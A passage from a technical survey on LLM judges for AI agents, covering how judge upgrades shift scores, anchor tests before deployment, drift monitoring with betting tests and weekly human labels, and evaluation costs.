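The new Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score. Its average score made it look only more lenient, and its output had no formatting errors to alert a developer. It also wrote specific comments about each proposal. The researchers then asked it to list defects without giving a score. Unlike the old version, it found more defects in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones, so it had failed only at converting its assessment into a number.

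The 93% is much stronger evidence that the judge was unusable for this task than the 59% change in Mistral's top selection. Two unrelated selections of 30% would differ in about 70% of their members, so a 59% change is close to no relation. But 38% of the old Mistral's selection also changed when it scored the proposals again. A later analysis in the paper implies different figures, about 34% for Mistral and 52% for Gemma. With so many tied scores, the selection depends heavily on how the software breaks ties, which may explain the discrepancy for Mistral.

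The same model worked better with reworded instructions and on a different task. When the researchers reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the model gave its most common score to 50% to 73% of the anchors instead of about 90%. On 48 pieces of code, half of them with planted bugs, it gave its most common score to only 31%, and the new version separated good code from bad almost as well as the old one. Developers therefore have to check a new model with the instructions they will give it and on the kind of work it will evaluate.

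A new prompt should count as a new evaluator, because changing the instructions can matter as much as changing the model. In *SoundnessBench*, Llama 3.3 70B recognized 5% of the weak proposals with a standard prompt and 56% with a more aggressive one, but its recognition of strong proposals fell from 100% to 74%.

Zhang and Yang also considered whether the newer versions scored differently because they knew more about the subjects. When they gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same facts about each proposal, the difference in scores shrank by only 0.06 standard deviations. Irrelevant facts reduced it by more. Missing background facts therefore probably don't explain the difference, although the facts provided covered few of the flaws that human reviewers had identified.

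### A test before deployment

Zhang and Yang propose that developers test a new judge on anchors before using its scores. They estimate that the test takes about 200 calls. It consists of three questions, answered in order.

1. **Does the new judge still tell items apart?** If one score accounts for more than half of its scores, or if the gap between sound and flawed anchors is below 0.30 standard deviations, the developers should withhold the judge.
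2. **Has the order changed by more than ordinary variation?** If rank agreement between the versions is lower than each version's agreement with itself, the developers should rescore the old items or keep the old judge.
3. **Do the versions often disagree about what passes?** If more than 10% of the anchors are on different sides of the pass mark, the developers should fit a score mapping on the anchors.

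The order of the questions matters because a mapping is useless if the scores no longer differ, and it can't correct a changed ranking. The first question needs both of its checks. Mistral's gap of 0.24 was so close to the threshold that it triggered the alarm in only about half of the anchor resamples, whereas the concentration of its scores was unmistakable.

The researchers then tried the test on two pairs of models available only through a provider's service. Each trial used 288 calls, because both judges scored all 48 anchors three times. The pass mark was 6.

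On the 48 anchor proposals, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 but separated sound proposals from flawed ones almost as well. Their pass decisions differed on six anchors (12.5%), so the researchers concluded that a score mapping was appropriate. They tested the mapping on 220 other proposals, where GPT-5.5 was 0.73 standard deviations stricter and 33% of pass decisions differed. The mapping reduced the share that differed to 19%.

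DeepSeek's V4 Pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than the smaller V4 Flash and separated the anchors slightly better. Their pass decisions differed in 16.7% of cases. The researchers again recommended a mapping but didn't test one on further proposals.

In both trials, the researchers applied only the checks on the gap between anchors and the pass mark. They skipped the question of whether the two judges rank the anchors in the same order, which would have changed the result for GPT. Rank agreement between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the anchors was 0.85, lower than each judge's agreement with itself (0.89 and 0.92). By the test's own rules, the researchers should have rescored the items or kept the old judge. The same is true of Qwen, which they treat as suitable for a mapping. Almost any real difference between two judges will lower their rank agreement a little, so this question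 needs a margin for differences too small to matter.

The anchors also gave an imprecise estimate. With six disagreements among 48 anchors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 25%, which includes the 10% threshold. Zhang and Yang recommend checking a larger set when a result is close to a threshold. They found that about 24 anchors were enough for judges that clearly worked, as long as the set included both sound and flawed items.

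The test is still a proposal. The researchers set its thresholds after seeing data from the three open-weight upgrades, and five pairs of models are too few to show how often each kind of change occurs. Switching to a different family of models may be more disruptive. Among 12 such pairs, between 40% and 77% of the top selection changed, and the judges disagreed on up to 59% of pass decisions.

Nobody has tried the test on agent runs. Developers could build a similar anchor set from stored runs, including some with planted errors such as a wrong booking date. The check for one dominant score would need changing for a judge that only passes or fails runs, because a good judge will pass more than half of a strong agent's runs.

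### Is a newer model a better judge?

The evidence from agent runs is mixed. The study of the Universal Verifier switched two older evaluators to GPT-5.2, replacing GPT-4o in WebVoyager's judge and o4-mini in WebJudge. The table shows how their agreement with people changed on the study's two sets of web runs.

| Evaluator and runs | False positives | False negatives | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, 140 runs | 45% → 10% | 24% → 44% | 0.31 → 0.43 |
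| WebVoyager, 106 runs | 60% → 28% | 12% → 18% | 0.13 → 0.36 |
| WebJudge, 140 runs | 22% → 7% | 33% → 57% | 0.44 → 0.33 |
| WebJudge, 106 runs | 40% → 26% | 12% → 29% | 0.26 → 0.31 |

Both evaluators became stricter. That helped WebVoyager's judge, which had passed far too many failures, but it made WebJudge worse on the 140 runs.

Whether the change helps also depends on how the judge is used. On the 140 runs, the precision of WebVoyager's judge rose from about 70% to 88%, so a developer selecting training examples would prefer the new version. A developer who wanted a success rate without correcting for the judge's errors would have been better off with the old one. People passed about 58% of the runs. The old judge passed 63%, which was close because its false passes and false failures partly cancelled out, while the new judge passed only 37%.

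The researchers also ran the Universal Verifier on several models, using the same criteria. The false positive rate on outcomes was 3% with GPT-5, 12% with GPT-5.1, 0% with GPT-5.2 and 3% with GPT-5.4. Kappa was highest with GPT-5.1, at 0.74, and between 0.68 and 0.70 with the others. These differences are too small to rank the models, since kappa ranged from 0.64 to 0.71 in another experiment that repeated the same instructions. But the results don't show that each release improved on the one before.

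*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) compared judges on a benchmark of tasks in 26 simulated iPhone apps. People labelled 128 runs of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark's usual judge (GPT-5.4 Mini) and five alternatives then scored the same runs.

| Judge | Kappa with people | Share of runs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 35.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.77 | 39.1% |
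| GPT-5 mini | 0.72 | 35.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 30.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.67 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 20.3% |

The full GPT-5.4 did worst, although it is larger than GPT-5.4 Mini. It wrongly passed only one run but wrongly failed 27. These counts imply that people passed 52 of the 128 runs, or 41%, although one of the paper's tables gives 35%. Replacing GPT-5.4 Mini with the full model would have roughly halved the agent's measured success rate.

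Jang and colleagues conclude that changing the judge doesn't alter their findings. The 128 runs all come from one agent, so they can't establish this for comparisons between agents. A further check shows that a new judge can affect agents unequally. On runs where the agents also received a text description of the screen, GPT-5.4 Mini as judge passed 37.0% of the runs by GPT-5.4 and 33.6% of those by GPT-5.4 Mini. Gemini 3 Flash passed 44.1% and 34.4%. The gap between the agents grew from 3.4 to 9.7 percentage points, although their order stayed the same.

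Studies of text answers also give little reason to assume that upgrading a judge makes it more accurate. Yang and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen3 and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model. They tested each version against the next on three sets of paired answers, for 18 tests in all. After correction for multiple tests, only two improvements were significant, and both came from replacing the smallest Qwen3 with the next size up. On LLMBar, the set designed to mislead judges, that change raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%.

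None of the MiniMax releases differed from the one before by more than 2.2 percentage points. The tests could have missed small improvements, but a developer couldn't count on a new release being noticeably better. Larger models weren't reliably better either. On a set of 200 technical answers, the largest Qwen3 matched 53.0% of the labels and the smallest matched 59.5%, though their confidence intervals overlapped. The most accurate judge also differed between datasets, so a developer can't choose a replacement from one general ranking.

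Taking several votes from the same judge was no substitute for using a better judge. With the smallest Qwen3 as the judge, accuracy on LLMBar rose only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five, because the judge usually repeated its mistakes.

Judging research proposals remains difficult even for recent models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can identify which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. To make the labels reliable, the researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark includes only their strong preferences. Claude Fable 5 matched these preferences on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for people.

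Fable 5's score of 60% on 92 pairs has a 95% interval of about 50% to 69%, so its judgments were barely distinguishable from guessing. A developer therefore can't assume that a recent model that does well at other tasks will also judge proposals well.

### Keeping results comparable

Developers can keep results comparable by keeping the old evaluator, running both evaluators for a time, rescoring stored runs or starting a new series of results. The best choice depends on what changed with the new evaluator and what data they have stored.

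Keeping the old evaluator is the simplest option while it still works. If its model has public weights, developers can store an exact copy, together with the instructions, the settings and the software that reads the verdicts. Developers who use a provider's service can request a dated version, but they can't verify that the provider has left it unchanged. Keeping the old evaluator is a good way to finish a comparison that has already started, but a poor way to assess agents that behave in new ways, because it doesn't correct the errors the evaluator makes on them.

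Running both evaluators on the same new runs shows how much of a change comes from the judge. Take the earlier example of an agent whose measured success rate rises from 70% to 75% in the week that its developers switch judges. If the old judge also scores the 400 runs from that week and passes 71%, then four of the five points come from the judge. The margin of error for this difference depends on how many verdicts changed in each direction:

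$$\text{95\% margin} = \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{(u + d) - \frac{(u - d)^2}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of runs, $u$ is the number that only the new judge passed, and $d$ is the number that only the old judge passed. If $n$ is 400, $u$ is 36 and $d$ is 20, the new judge's pass rate is 4 points higher, with a margin of 3.6 points. If each judge scored a separate set of 400 runs, the margin would be about 6 points.

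The four-point difference applies only to this agent and these tasks, so it can't be used to adjust every old result. In iOSWorld, the same change of judge added 7.1 points to one agent's score and 0.8 to another's, so no single adjustment would have been right for both.

Rescoring avoids that assumption because the new evaluator scores every agent's stored runs. It also works when the order of items has changed. Developers must have kept everything the new evaluator reads, which may include screenshots and tool results that the old one did not use. An evaluator that inspects the environment also needs the environment's final state, or a way to rebuild it. If the new evaluator is biased against an older agent's style, that bias will affect the whole history of scores.

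Rescoring only some items can be enough to approximate a new judge's selections. In a simulation with Qwen, Zhang and Yang tried to reproduce the top 30% that the new judge would select if it rescored everything. Using the old scores unchanged gave an F1 of 0.78, a mapping fitted on the anchors gave 0.83, and combining old scores with 80 to 150 calls to the new judge gave 0.90 to 0.94. However, human reviewers gave higher ratings to the proposals selected by the mapping alone, so matching the new judge more closely didn't lead to better choices.

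Starting a new series of results makes sense when the old runs are gone, the old evaluator had a serious fault, or the developers have changed their definition of success. They should mark the break wherever they publish the results and avoid plotting both series as one line. Rerunning at least a few of the old agents under the new evaluator gives readers some basis for comparison, although providers may have retired those agents.

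Human labels can sometimes keep success rates comparable after a judge is replaced, without converting the old judge's scores to match the new one's. PPI++, described earlier, uses these labels to estimate the success rate that people would have reported. With enough randomly chosen labels, the judge's quality affects the width of the confidence interval but doesn't bias the estimate. The corrected rates stay comparable as long as people apply the same written standard before and after the replacement.

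The developers can't reuse the old judge's error rates or verdicts in that calculation. They have to run the new judge on the labelled runs and measure its errors. If they have stored those runs in full, this takes some model calls but no new human labels, unless the agent is new too.

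## Detecting changes in an evaluator during use

An evaluator can change, or stop suiting its task, without anyone deciding to replace it. The provider may update the model behind a judge, or users may start making requests that the judge handles badly. At first, the operator may notice only that the agent's success rate has fallen, or that people reviewing a few runs disagree with the judge more often.

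### Four causes of a falling score

Suppose the restaurant agent's measured success rate falls from 75% to 70% in a month. The agent may have got worse, for example because an update made it misread dates. The judge may have changed, for example because the provider's model has become stricter. The cases may have changed, for example because more restaurants now ask for a deposit. Or the standard for success may have changed. If the company used to accept a table half an hour from the requested time and no longer does, the judge's agreement with people falls at once, and the measured success rate falls when somebody updates the judge's instructions.

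Developers can tell these causes apart if they have kept some old runs.

| Cause | Evaluator rescores old runs | People relabel old runs | People label new runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent got worse | Same verdicts | Same labels | More failures, but the evaluator's error rates are unchanged |
| The evaluator changed | Different verdicts | Same labels | Its error rates differ, even on familiar tasks |
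| The cases changed | Same verdicts | Same labels | Any extra errors are mostly on the new kinds of case |
| People want something else | Same verdicts | Different labels | The evaluator disagrees more, even on familiar tasks |

Harder tasks can also lower an agent's success rate without affecting the evaluator. Rerunning the current agent on a fixed set of tasks shows whether the agent itself has got worse. *AgentAssay* (2026) does this with a test that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, because each trial may cost $0.01 to $1.00.

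Several causes can also occur together. A new version of an agent may fail in ways the judge has never seen, so the cases change along with the agent. For example, the coding judges described earlier accepted more failed patches from more capable agents.

*AgentJudgeBench* (2026) tested judges of agents' tool calls on easy, medium and hard versions of the same tasks. Agreement with the reference fell as the tasks got harder, and it fell about 1.5 times as fast when the judges had no correct answer to consult. On hard tasks without that answer, agreement stayed at 77–82% however capable the judge was. A shift towards harder requests could therefore reduce agreement even if the judge stayed the same, although the benchmark didn't follow any judge over time.

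Changes in what people want are the hardest to establish, because people judge inconsistently even when their preferences stay the same. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas twice, typically about three weeks apart. One idea was the same both times, and its average rating rose by 0.44 points out of 10. The 95% interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the group's standard may not have changed. Individual ratings varied so much that one person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points to count as a clear change of mind.

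Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues tuned an AI evaluator to the first ratings and used it to choose new ideas. The new ideas seemed better, but the improvement disappeared once they subtracted the rise in ratings of the unchanged idea. That correction is noisy, so the improvement may have been real but too small to detect.

People also revise their criteria as they see more outputs, which *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls criteria drift. Several people need to relabel several old runs to distinguish a new standard from ordinary inconsistency.

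### Has the model behind the judge changed?

Checking directly whether a model has changed requires no human labels. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months. Each time, they requested one token of output and the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between calls, so the researchers looked for jumps far outside a model's usual variation.

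They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the 189 services, or a little under one per service per year. None of the 19 OpenAI services changed, while 34 of the 37 changes affected models with public weights, which several companies host. Two providers replied that they couldn't share details and two didn't reply, so nobody has confirmed what happened in any of these cases.

At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, but only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the necessary probabilities. For the others, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) proposes a method that uses only the output text. It finds prompts for which a model is almost equally likely to give either of two answers, because even a tiny change to the model can then change which answer is more likely.

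These checks detect changes in the model or the computers running it, but they don't show whether its judgments have changed. Finding that out requires having the judge rescore some old items. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that upgrading a judge within one model family shifted essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. Rescoring 20 fixed essays detected four of the five shifts in the study.

### Rescoring anchors alongside new items

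Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, combines this kind of rescoring with a monitor of the system being judged. It works as follows.

1. A cheap judge scores every new item, and a strong judge scores a random sample of them, 30% in the main setup. The monitor combines the two using a form of prediction-powered inference and tests whether quality has fallen. It tests each topic and criterion separately, because a mild decline in one topic went undetected when Li pooled all the topics.
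2. Before monitoring begins, the developers set aside 200 items with human labels as anchors. The strong judge scores all of them, which shows how far its scores are from people's on average.
3. After every fifth new item, the strong judge scores one randomly chosen anchor again.
4. A second test checks whether the average gap between the judge and people has moved. The anchors and their labels are fixed, so a lasting shift can come only from the judge.
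5. A rule uses the results of both tests to blame the system, the judge or neither.

The anchor test is a series of bets that the judge has changed. Li first rescales each gap to a number between 0 and 1, $g = (\text{judge's score} - \text{human score} + 1)/2$, so that 0.5 means the two agree. If $q$ is the average at the start, the bet that the judge has become stricter starts with a wealth of 1 and updates it after each rescored anchor:

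$$W_n = W_{n-1}\,\big[1 + \lambda_n\,(q - g_n)\big]$$

The stake $\lambda_n$ depends only on earlier results, so the test can't adjust it after seeing the new score. If the judge hasn't changed, $g_n$ equals $q$ on average and the bet is fair. Wealth may rise by luck, but its expected value stays at 1. If the judge has become stricter, $g_n$ is usually below $q$ and the wealth tends to grow. A parallel bet on leniency uses $g_n - q$ instead.

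Suppose $q$ is 0.50 and the judge then becomes stricter by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average $g$ falls to 0.45. If every score fell by exactly 0.10, a stake of 1 would multiply the wealth by 1.05 at each rescored anchor, and the wealth would reach 100 after 95 rescored anchors, or 475 new items.

Li's first dataset has five criteria, each of which can change in two directions, so there are ten bets. To keep the total risk of a false alarm at or below 10%, each bet is allowed a 1% risk, so the alarm sounds when any bet's wealth reaches 100.

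The operator can check the wealth as often as they like, because no rule for when to stop can make a fair game profitable on average. If the chance of ever turning 1 into 100 were more than 1%, a gambler could profit on average by stopping at 100, so the chance must be 1% or less. This limit, known as Ville's inequality, covers the whole period of monitoring. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses the same inequality for audits in which earlier results determine what to test next.

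Repeating an ordinary test at the 5% level increases the chance of at least one false alarm. Over 52 independent weekly tests, that chance is 93%.

### Blaming the system or the judge

If the judge becomes stricter, the system appears to get worse, and the quality alarm may sound before the anchor alarm. Li's method therefore waits before attributing the decline to the system. Let $\tau_{\text{sys}}$ and $\tau_{\text{anc}}$ be the positions at which the quality and anchor alarms first sound, and let $G$ be a waiting period measured in new items. If only one alarm sounds, the other's position is set to infinity.

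$$\text{blame} = \begin{cases}\text{judge} & \text{if } \tau_{\text{anc}} \le \tau_{\text{sys}} + G\\ \text{system} & \text{if } \tau_{\text{anc}} > \tau_{\text{sys}} + G\\ \text{neither} & \text{if no alarm sounds}\end{cases}$$

Li tested the monitor on chat answers from HelpSteer2 and summaries from the TL;DR dataset. Each simulated stream had 1,200 items, and any change came after the first 300. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge, which made scores slightly more lenient. In another, the same model received a stricter prompt. Half of the 120 streams with the stricter prompt also included a real decline in the system.

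| What changed | Result | Chat answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's model version | Blamed the judge | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Judge's prompt | Blamed the judge | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| System only | Blamed the system | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Nothing | False alarm | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |
| Nothing | False alarm from a repeated z-test | 75% | 67% |

The 60 streams all contain the same change of model, so the first row is weak evidence about other version changes. Elsewhere, Li counts 58 detections on the chat answers, probably because two of the alarms came before the change. Detection was also slow, with a median delay of 498 items for the version change and 370 for the stricter prompt.

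The stricter prompt better tests whether the monitor mistakes a change in the evaluator for a decline in the system. The quality alarm responds only to falling scores, so the more lenient model was very unlikely to trigger it. With the stricter prompt, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the system in 29 of the 120 chat streams when it waited 50 items and in 10 when it waited 300. A longer wait reduces these errors but delays the response to a real decline.

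If both the system and the judge have changed, Li counts blaming the judge as correct. This is reasonable, since quality alarms from a changed judge aren't reliable. But the operator then has to assess the system again, or the real decline will go unnoticed.

The z-test compares recent anchor scores with the starting average every time a new score arrives. Li describes this as the industry default. Page–Hinkley, an older change detector, is a fairer comparison for the betting test. Li set Page–Hinkley's alarm threshold using 60 streams without a change, whereas the betting test needed no such streams. Page–Hinkley gave false alarms on 8% of unchanged chat streams, but it detected the new model version only 8% of the time.

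Li puts the monitor's cost at about 0.64 of the cost of having the strong judge score everything. Of this, 0.125 is for the cheap judge, 0.30 for the strong judge's sample and 0.20 for the anchors. The 110 correct results were obtained with the longest wait, which raised the total to 0.68–0.71 on the chat answers. A setup costing 0.21 missed most declines in the system. When Li used only 50 anchors and rescored one after every 20 items, the monitor detected the new model version in just 4 of 60 streams. None of these figures include the cost of human labels.

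### What fixed anchors can't show

Stable anchor scores suggest that the judge hasn't changed, but they don't show that it is right, since a judge can make the same mistakes consistently, as Im's judge did. The average gap on anchors can also be misleading. Zhang and Yang found that the newer Gemma was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on anchors but only 0.11 stricter on other proposals.

More seriously, anchors can't reveal that the evaluator fails on new kinds of case. Suppose the restaurant agent succeeds on 75% of 1,000 runs, and the judge's errors cancel out so that it also reports 75%. Then restaurants start asking for deposits in 200 of every 1,000 runs. The agent pays correctly in half of these, but the judge never checks the payment and passes them all. Nothing changes in the other 800 runs.

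The true success rate falls to 70%, but the judge's estimate is 80%. The anchors contain no deposits, so their scores stay the same. Li's quality test wouldn't help either, because it relies on the strong judge's scores. Only a person who looked at some of the new runs would find the problem.

### Retuning a judge when the cases change

Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, studied how to restore a judge's agreement with people when the cases change but the judge's model doesn't. They used German and English customer-service chats from an online-shopping benchmark, with human ratings for bias, toxicity and personalization. Each simulated stream had 500 chat turns, and the mix of high and low human ratings changed abruptly after turn 214. This made familiar cases more or less common, which is a milder test than introducing new kinds of case, such as the deposits.

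The researchers used several methods to retune the judge's prompt after turns 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417. Rubric Synthesis has a stronger model write 12 new scoring guides, tests them against the current one and keeps the best. SIMBA adds rules and examples based on earlier results. The table shows the judge's median error, in points on a 1-to-5 scale, for two kinds of stream.

| Judge and method | Stream | Before the change | Just after | After the next retuning | At the end |
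|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, Rubric Synthesis | Low–First | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, Rubric Synthesis | Split | 0.36 | 1.10 | 1.33 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4, SIMBA | Low–First | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Gemma 4, SIMBA | Split | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

By the end, all 12 combinations of judge and method tested on the changed streams were better than the original prompt, but most hadn't regained the advantage they had before the change.

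Judging by the published figures, the original GPT prompt also became more accurate after the change on both kinds of stream in the table, with its error falling from about 0.8 to between 0.6 and 0.7. Much of the "drift" in the GPT results therefore came from tuning the prompt too closely to the earlier cases. Kleinkop and colleagues mention this possibility but say their experiments don't establish it.

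The first retuning after the change had mixed results for the GPT judge with Rubric Synthesis. On the Low–First streams, the judge went from 12% worse than the original prompt to 11% better, because its error rose slightly while the original prompt's error rose more. On the Split streams, it went from 78% worse to 106% worse, possibly because Rubric Synthesis chose between scoring guides using the previous batch of turns, all of which came from before the change. By the next retuning, about half of the turns it used came from after the change. Developers should therefore test a revised judge on recent cases before they use it.

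Retuning the judge whenever recent errors exceeded a limit worked better than retuning on a fixed schedule in most trials. With GPT and Rubric Synthesis, the most responsive setting reduced the overall error on the Low–First streams from 0.53 to 0.47, but it also retuned the judge most often. This approach needs a steady supply of human ratings. The experiments provided a rating immediately for every turn, which few live services could do.

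Retuning can use a lot of tokens. In an earlier trial in which the cases did not change, the medium version of SIMBA used about 18.7 million tokens for 500 turns with Gemma, or about 37,000 per turn. The large version used 26.3 million and was no more accurate.

### Three hundred fresh labels a week

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system that Netflix used during a live experiment. A language model wrote short messages explaining why a member might like a recommended title. LLM judges checked hundreds of thousands of these messages a week against three required criteria and rejected those that failed.

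Every week, people labelled about 300 of the messages. The sample included messages that had passed at once, passed after revision or been dropped, with extra weight on newer titles. At least three people rated each message, and the majority verdict became the reference label. The researchers then compared both the judge and the individual raters with that label. The judge triggered an alert if, on any measure $M$,

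$$M_{\text{judge}} < \text{mean}(M_{\text{raters}}) - 2\,\text{sd}(M_{\text{raters}})$$

The measures were sensitivity, specificity and how often the judge rejected a bad message for the same reason people did. An alert would trigger retuning of the judge's rules on the expanded set of labels. A person would review the new rules before they went live, and the team kept the old ones in case it had to switch back.

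Because the bar depends on the raters, the judge isn't penalized when a week's messages are hard for everyone. But disagreement among the raters can also make the bar very low, as it can with Han and colleagues' z-score. If three raters have specificities of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.65, a judge that accepted half of the bad messages would pass. A minimum that doesn't depend on the raters would prevent this.

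The judge stayed above the threshold on every measure throughout the five-week experiment, including on new titles. No alert occurred, so automatic retuning never ran on the live service. The weekly reviews found problems that the measures had missed. Some comparisons between stand-up specials relied on shared tags despite the specials' very different cultural contexts, and some messages met every criterion but were confusing. When such a problem recurred, experts revised the written guidelines and retuned the judge.

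The study shows that a large service can collect and use these labels every week, and that reading individual cases reveals faults that don't appear in the agreement figures. It can't show how well the alert works, because the judge may have remained accurate or the alert threshold may have been too low to detect a decline. The researchers didn't deliberately make the judge worse to test this, and five weeks is too short to show how the system handles slower changes.

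Kong and colleagues also suggest that if fewer messages pass on the first attempt, the model writing them has got worse. Fewer would also pass if the judge had become stricter, so the operator would need to rescore some old messages before drawing that conclusion.

### Using anchors and fresh samples together

A four-step monitoring scheme for the restaurant agent could use anchors to detect changes in the evaluator without new human labels, and fresh samples to find its errors on new cases.

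1. Keep about 200 labelled runs as anchors, with everything the evaluator reads. Include successes and failures, some with planted errors such as a wrong date. Rescore them regularly and don't use them to tune the judge.
2. Each week, have people label a random sample of new runs before they see the judge's verdicts. These labels give the judge's current error rates and can correct the reported success rate.
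3. Label extra runs that involve new tasks, new tools or a new version of the agent. Analyse them separately, or weight them by their share of all runs, so that they don't distort the overall success rate.
4. Mix some old anchors into the weekly sample without marking them, to see whether people still give them the same labels.

If the judge's verdicts on the anchors change, the developers should treat it as a new evaluator and test it as they would a planned replacement. If people's labels on old runs change consistently, the developers should update the written standard and the anchors' labels. If the judge makes more errors only on new kinds of run, the developers should add rules to its instructions, test them on later runs and have a person review them. If none of this has happened but people find more failures on comparable tasks, the agent has probably got worse.

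If a judge only passes or fails runs, Li's test needs separate bets on the successful and failed anchors. Suppose half of the anchors are successes, and the judge's false positive and false negative rates both rise from 10% to 30%. Youden's J falls from 0.8 to 0.4, but a combined bet would miss the change because the extra passes and extra failures cancel out, leaving the average gap the same. Separate bets would detect it. They are also faster when only the false positive rate rises, needing about 48 rescored anchors with ideal stakes, compared with about 115 for a combined bet.

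With more fresh labels, the developers can detect smaller problems. If agreement falls from 90% to 80%, comparing two samples of 300 runs would detect the fall about 93% of the time, but comparing two samples of 50 would do so only about 29% of the time. Problems confined to a small share of runs are harder to find. If deposits occur in 2% of runs, a random sample of 300 will contain only about six, which is why the extra runs in step 3 matter. Weekly comparisons also need a statistical test that accounts for repeated checking.

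Anchors become less representative as the agent and its tasks change. Developers can add some of the newly labelled runs as a second anchor set with its own starting average. Keeping the first set lets them still compare the judge with its past behaviour.

Nobody seems to have tested such a scheme on agent runs. The studies by Li, Kleinkop and colleagues, and Kong and colleagues cover chat answers, summaries and recommendation messages. *E-valuator* (2025) does apply a betting test to agents, but it follows an evaluator's scores during a single run to detect when that run is likely to fail. It learns beforehand what scores successful and failed runs usually receive, so a change in the evaluator could make its warnings unreliable.

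Anchor monitoring may also cost more for agents than for short texts. A judge may have to process dozens of screenshots each time it rescores an anchor, and if the evaluator inspects the environment, someone would also need to restore that environment each time.

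## What evaluation costs and where money can be saved

Developers who evaluate an agent pay for its runs, a verdict on each run, human labels, building the evaluator, and checking it again whenever the evaluator, the agent or the tasks change. The cost of runs and verdicts grows with every run, while the other costs arise only occasionally and don't appear on a model provider's price list. Switching to a cheaper judge can therefore cost more than it saves, because the new judge has to be checked again.

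### Running the agent

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports spending about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine benchmarks, or about $1.84 a run. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) analyses the leaderboard's later records, in which costs vary widely. One pass over a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified cost a median of $163, but the cost per task ranged from $0.08 with DeepSeek R1 to $32 with Claude Opus 4.1. On GAIA, a set of 165 tasks for general assistants, the most expensive pass cost $2,829. The median prices for the seven benchmarks Ndzomga lists add up to about $800 per agent.

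For more recent models, *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one pass over SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, and that one over SWE-bench Multimodal costs more than $2,200 with the most expensive model. A team pays again for every version of the agent it tests. Leaderboards don't all count costs in the same way, so *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated them from token counts before comparing agents.

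Stopping runs early can save money. *EarlyEval* predicts from the first part of a run whether the agent will succeed, and reports that this preserves success rates and rankings on three benchmarks. However, a run stopped early leaves no final state for an evaluator to inspect, so it can't help validate the evaluator.

Using fewer tasks also saves money. A task that every agent solves can't be used to tell which agent is better. In the statistical model that Ndzomga uses, the information a task provides about an agent's ability is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's chance of solving it. This is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5, but only 0.09 when $p$ is 0.1 or 0.9. Ndzomga therefore keeps only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, which removes 44% to 70% of the tasks.

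In tests on agents whose results had not been used to choose the tasks, the best selection method still put at least 90% of pairs in the right order. Predictions of the agents' scores were much less reliable, especially for agents built on unfamiliar software. The shorter test is therefore suitable for ranking agents but not for reporting a success rate. It also depends on past verdicts being right, because a faulty check that rejects half of the valid answers to an easy task will make that task look ideal for the shorter test.

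### The price of a verdict

A verdict usually costs much less than the run it judges, but elaborate methods can multiply that cost without improving accuracy. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, Wang and colleagues' simple method used about 3,500 tokens per phone run. Marking the agent's taps on every screenshot used 21,900 tokens for almost the same accuracy. Checking intermediate goals used 18,800 and was about 13 points less accurate. WebJudge used about 20 times as many tokens as the simple method and also did worse. At an illustrative $2 per million tokens, a verdict would cost 0.7 cents with the simple method, 4.4 cents with tap marking and about 14 cents with WebJudge.

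The savings from cutting the evidence too far don't justify the loss of accuracy. When the simple judge saw only the final screenshot, it used about 1,000 tokens, but its accuracy fell from 90.8% to 83.8%. Shrinking the images reduced accuracy less. Twelve screenshots at a quarter of their original resolution contain the same number of pixels as 48 at a sixteenth, and the judge's accuracy was within a point either way. With 192 screenshots at one sixty-fourth, accuracy fell to 86.7%.

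These differences hardly matter to a team that has just paid a dollar or more for each run, but they matter more when the team is rescoring stored runs or monitoring a live service whose runs would happen anyway.

Human labels cost far more than automated ones. Figures from Zhuge and colleagues (2024) imply a cost of about 19 cents per run for their agent judge and almost $8 per run for the three human experts, who were paid only $15 an hour.

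### When the cheaper verdict costs more

A wrong verdict has a cost too, such as the time a developer spends investigating a failure that never happened. A fairer comparison between judges adds it in:

$$\text{cost per run} = \text{price of a verdict} + \text{error rate} \times \text{cost of an error}$$

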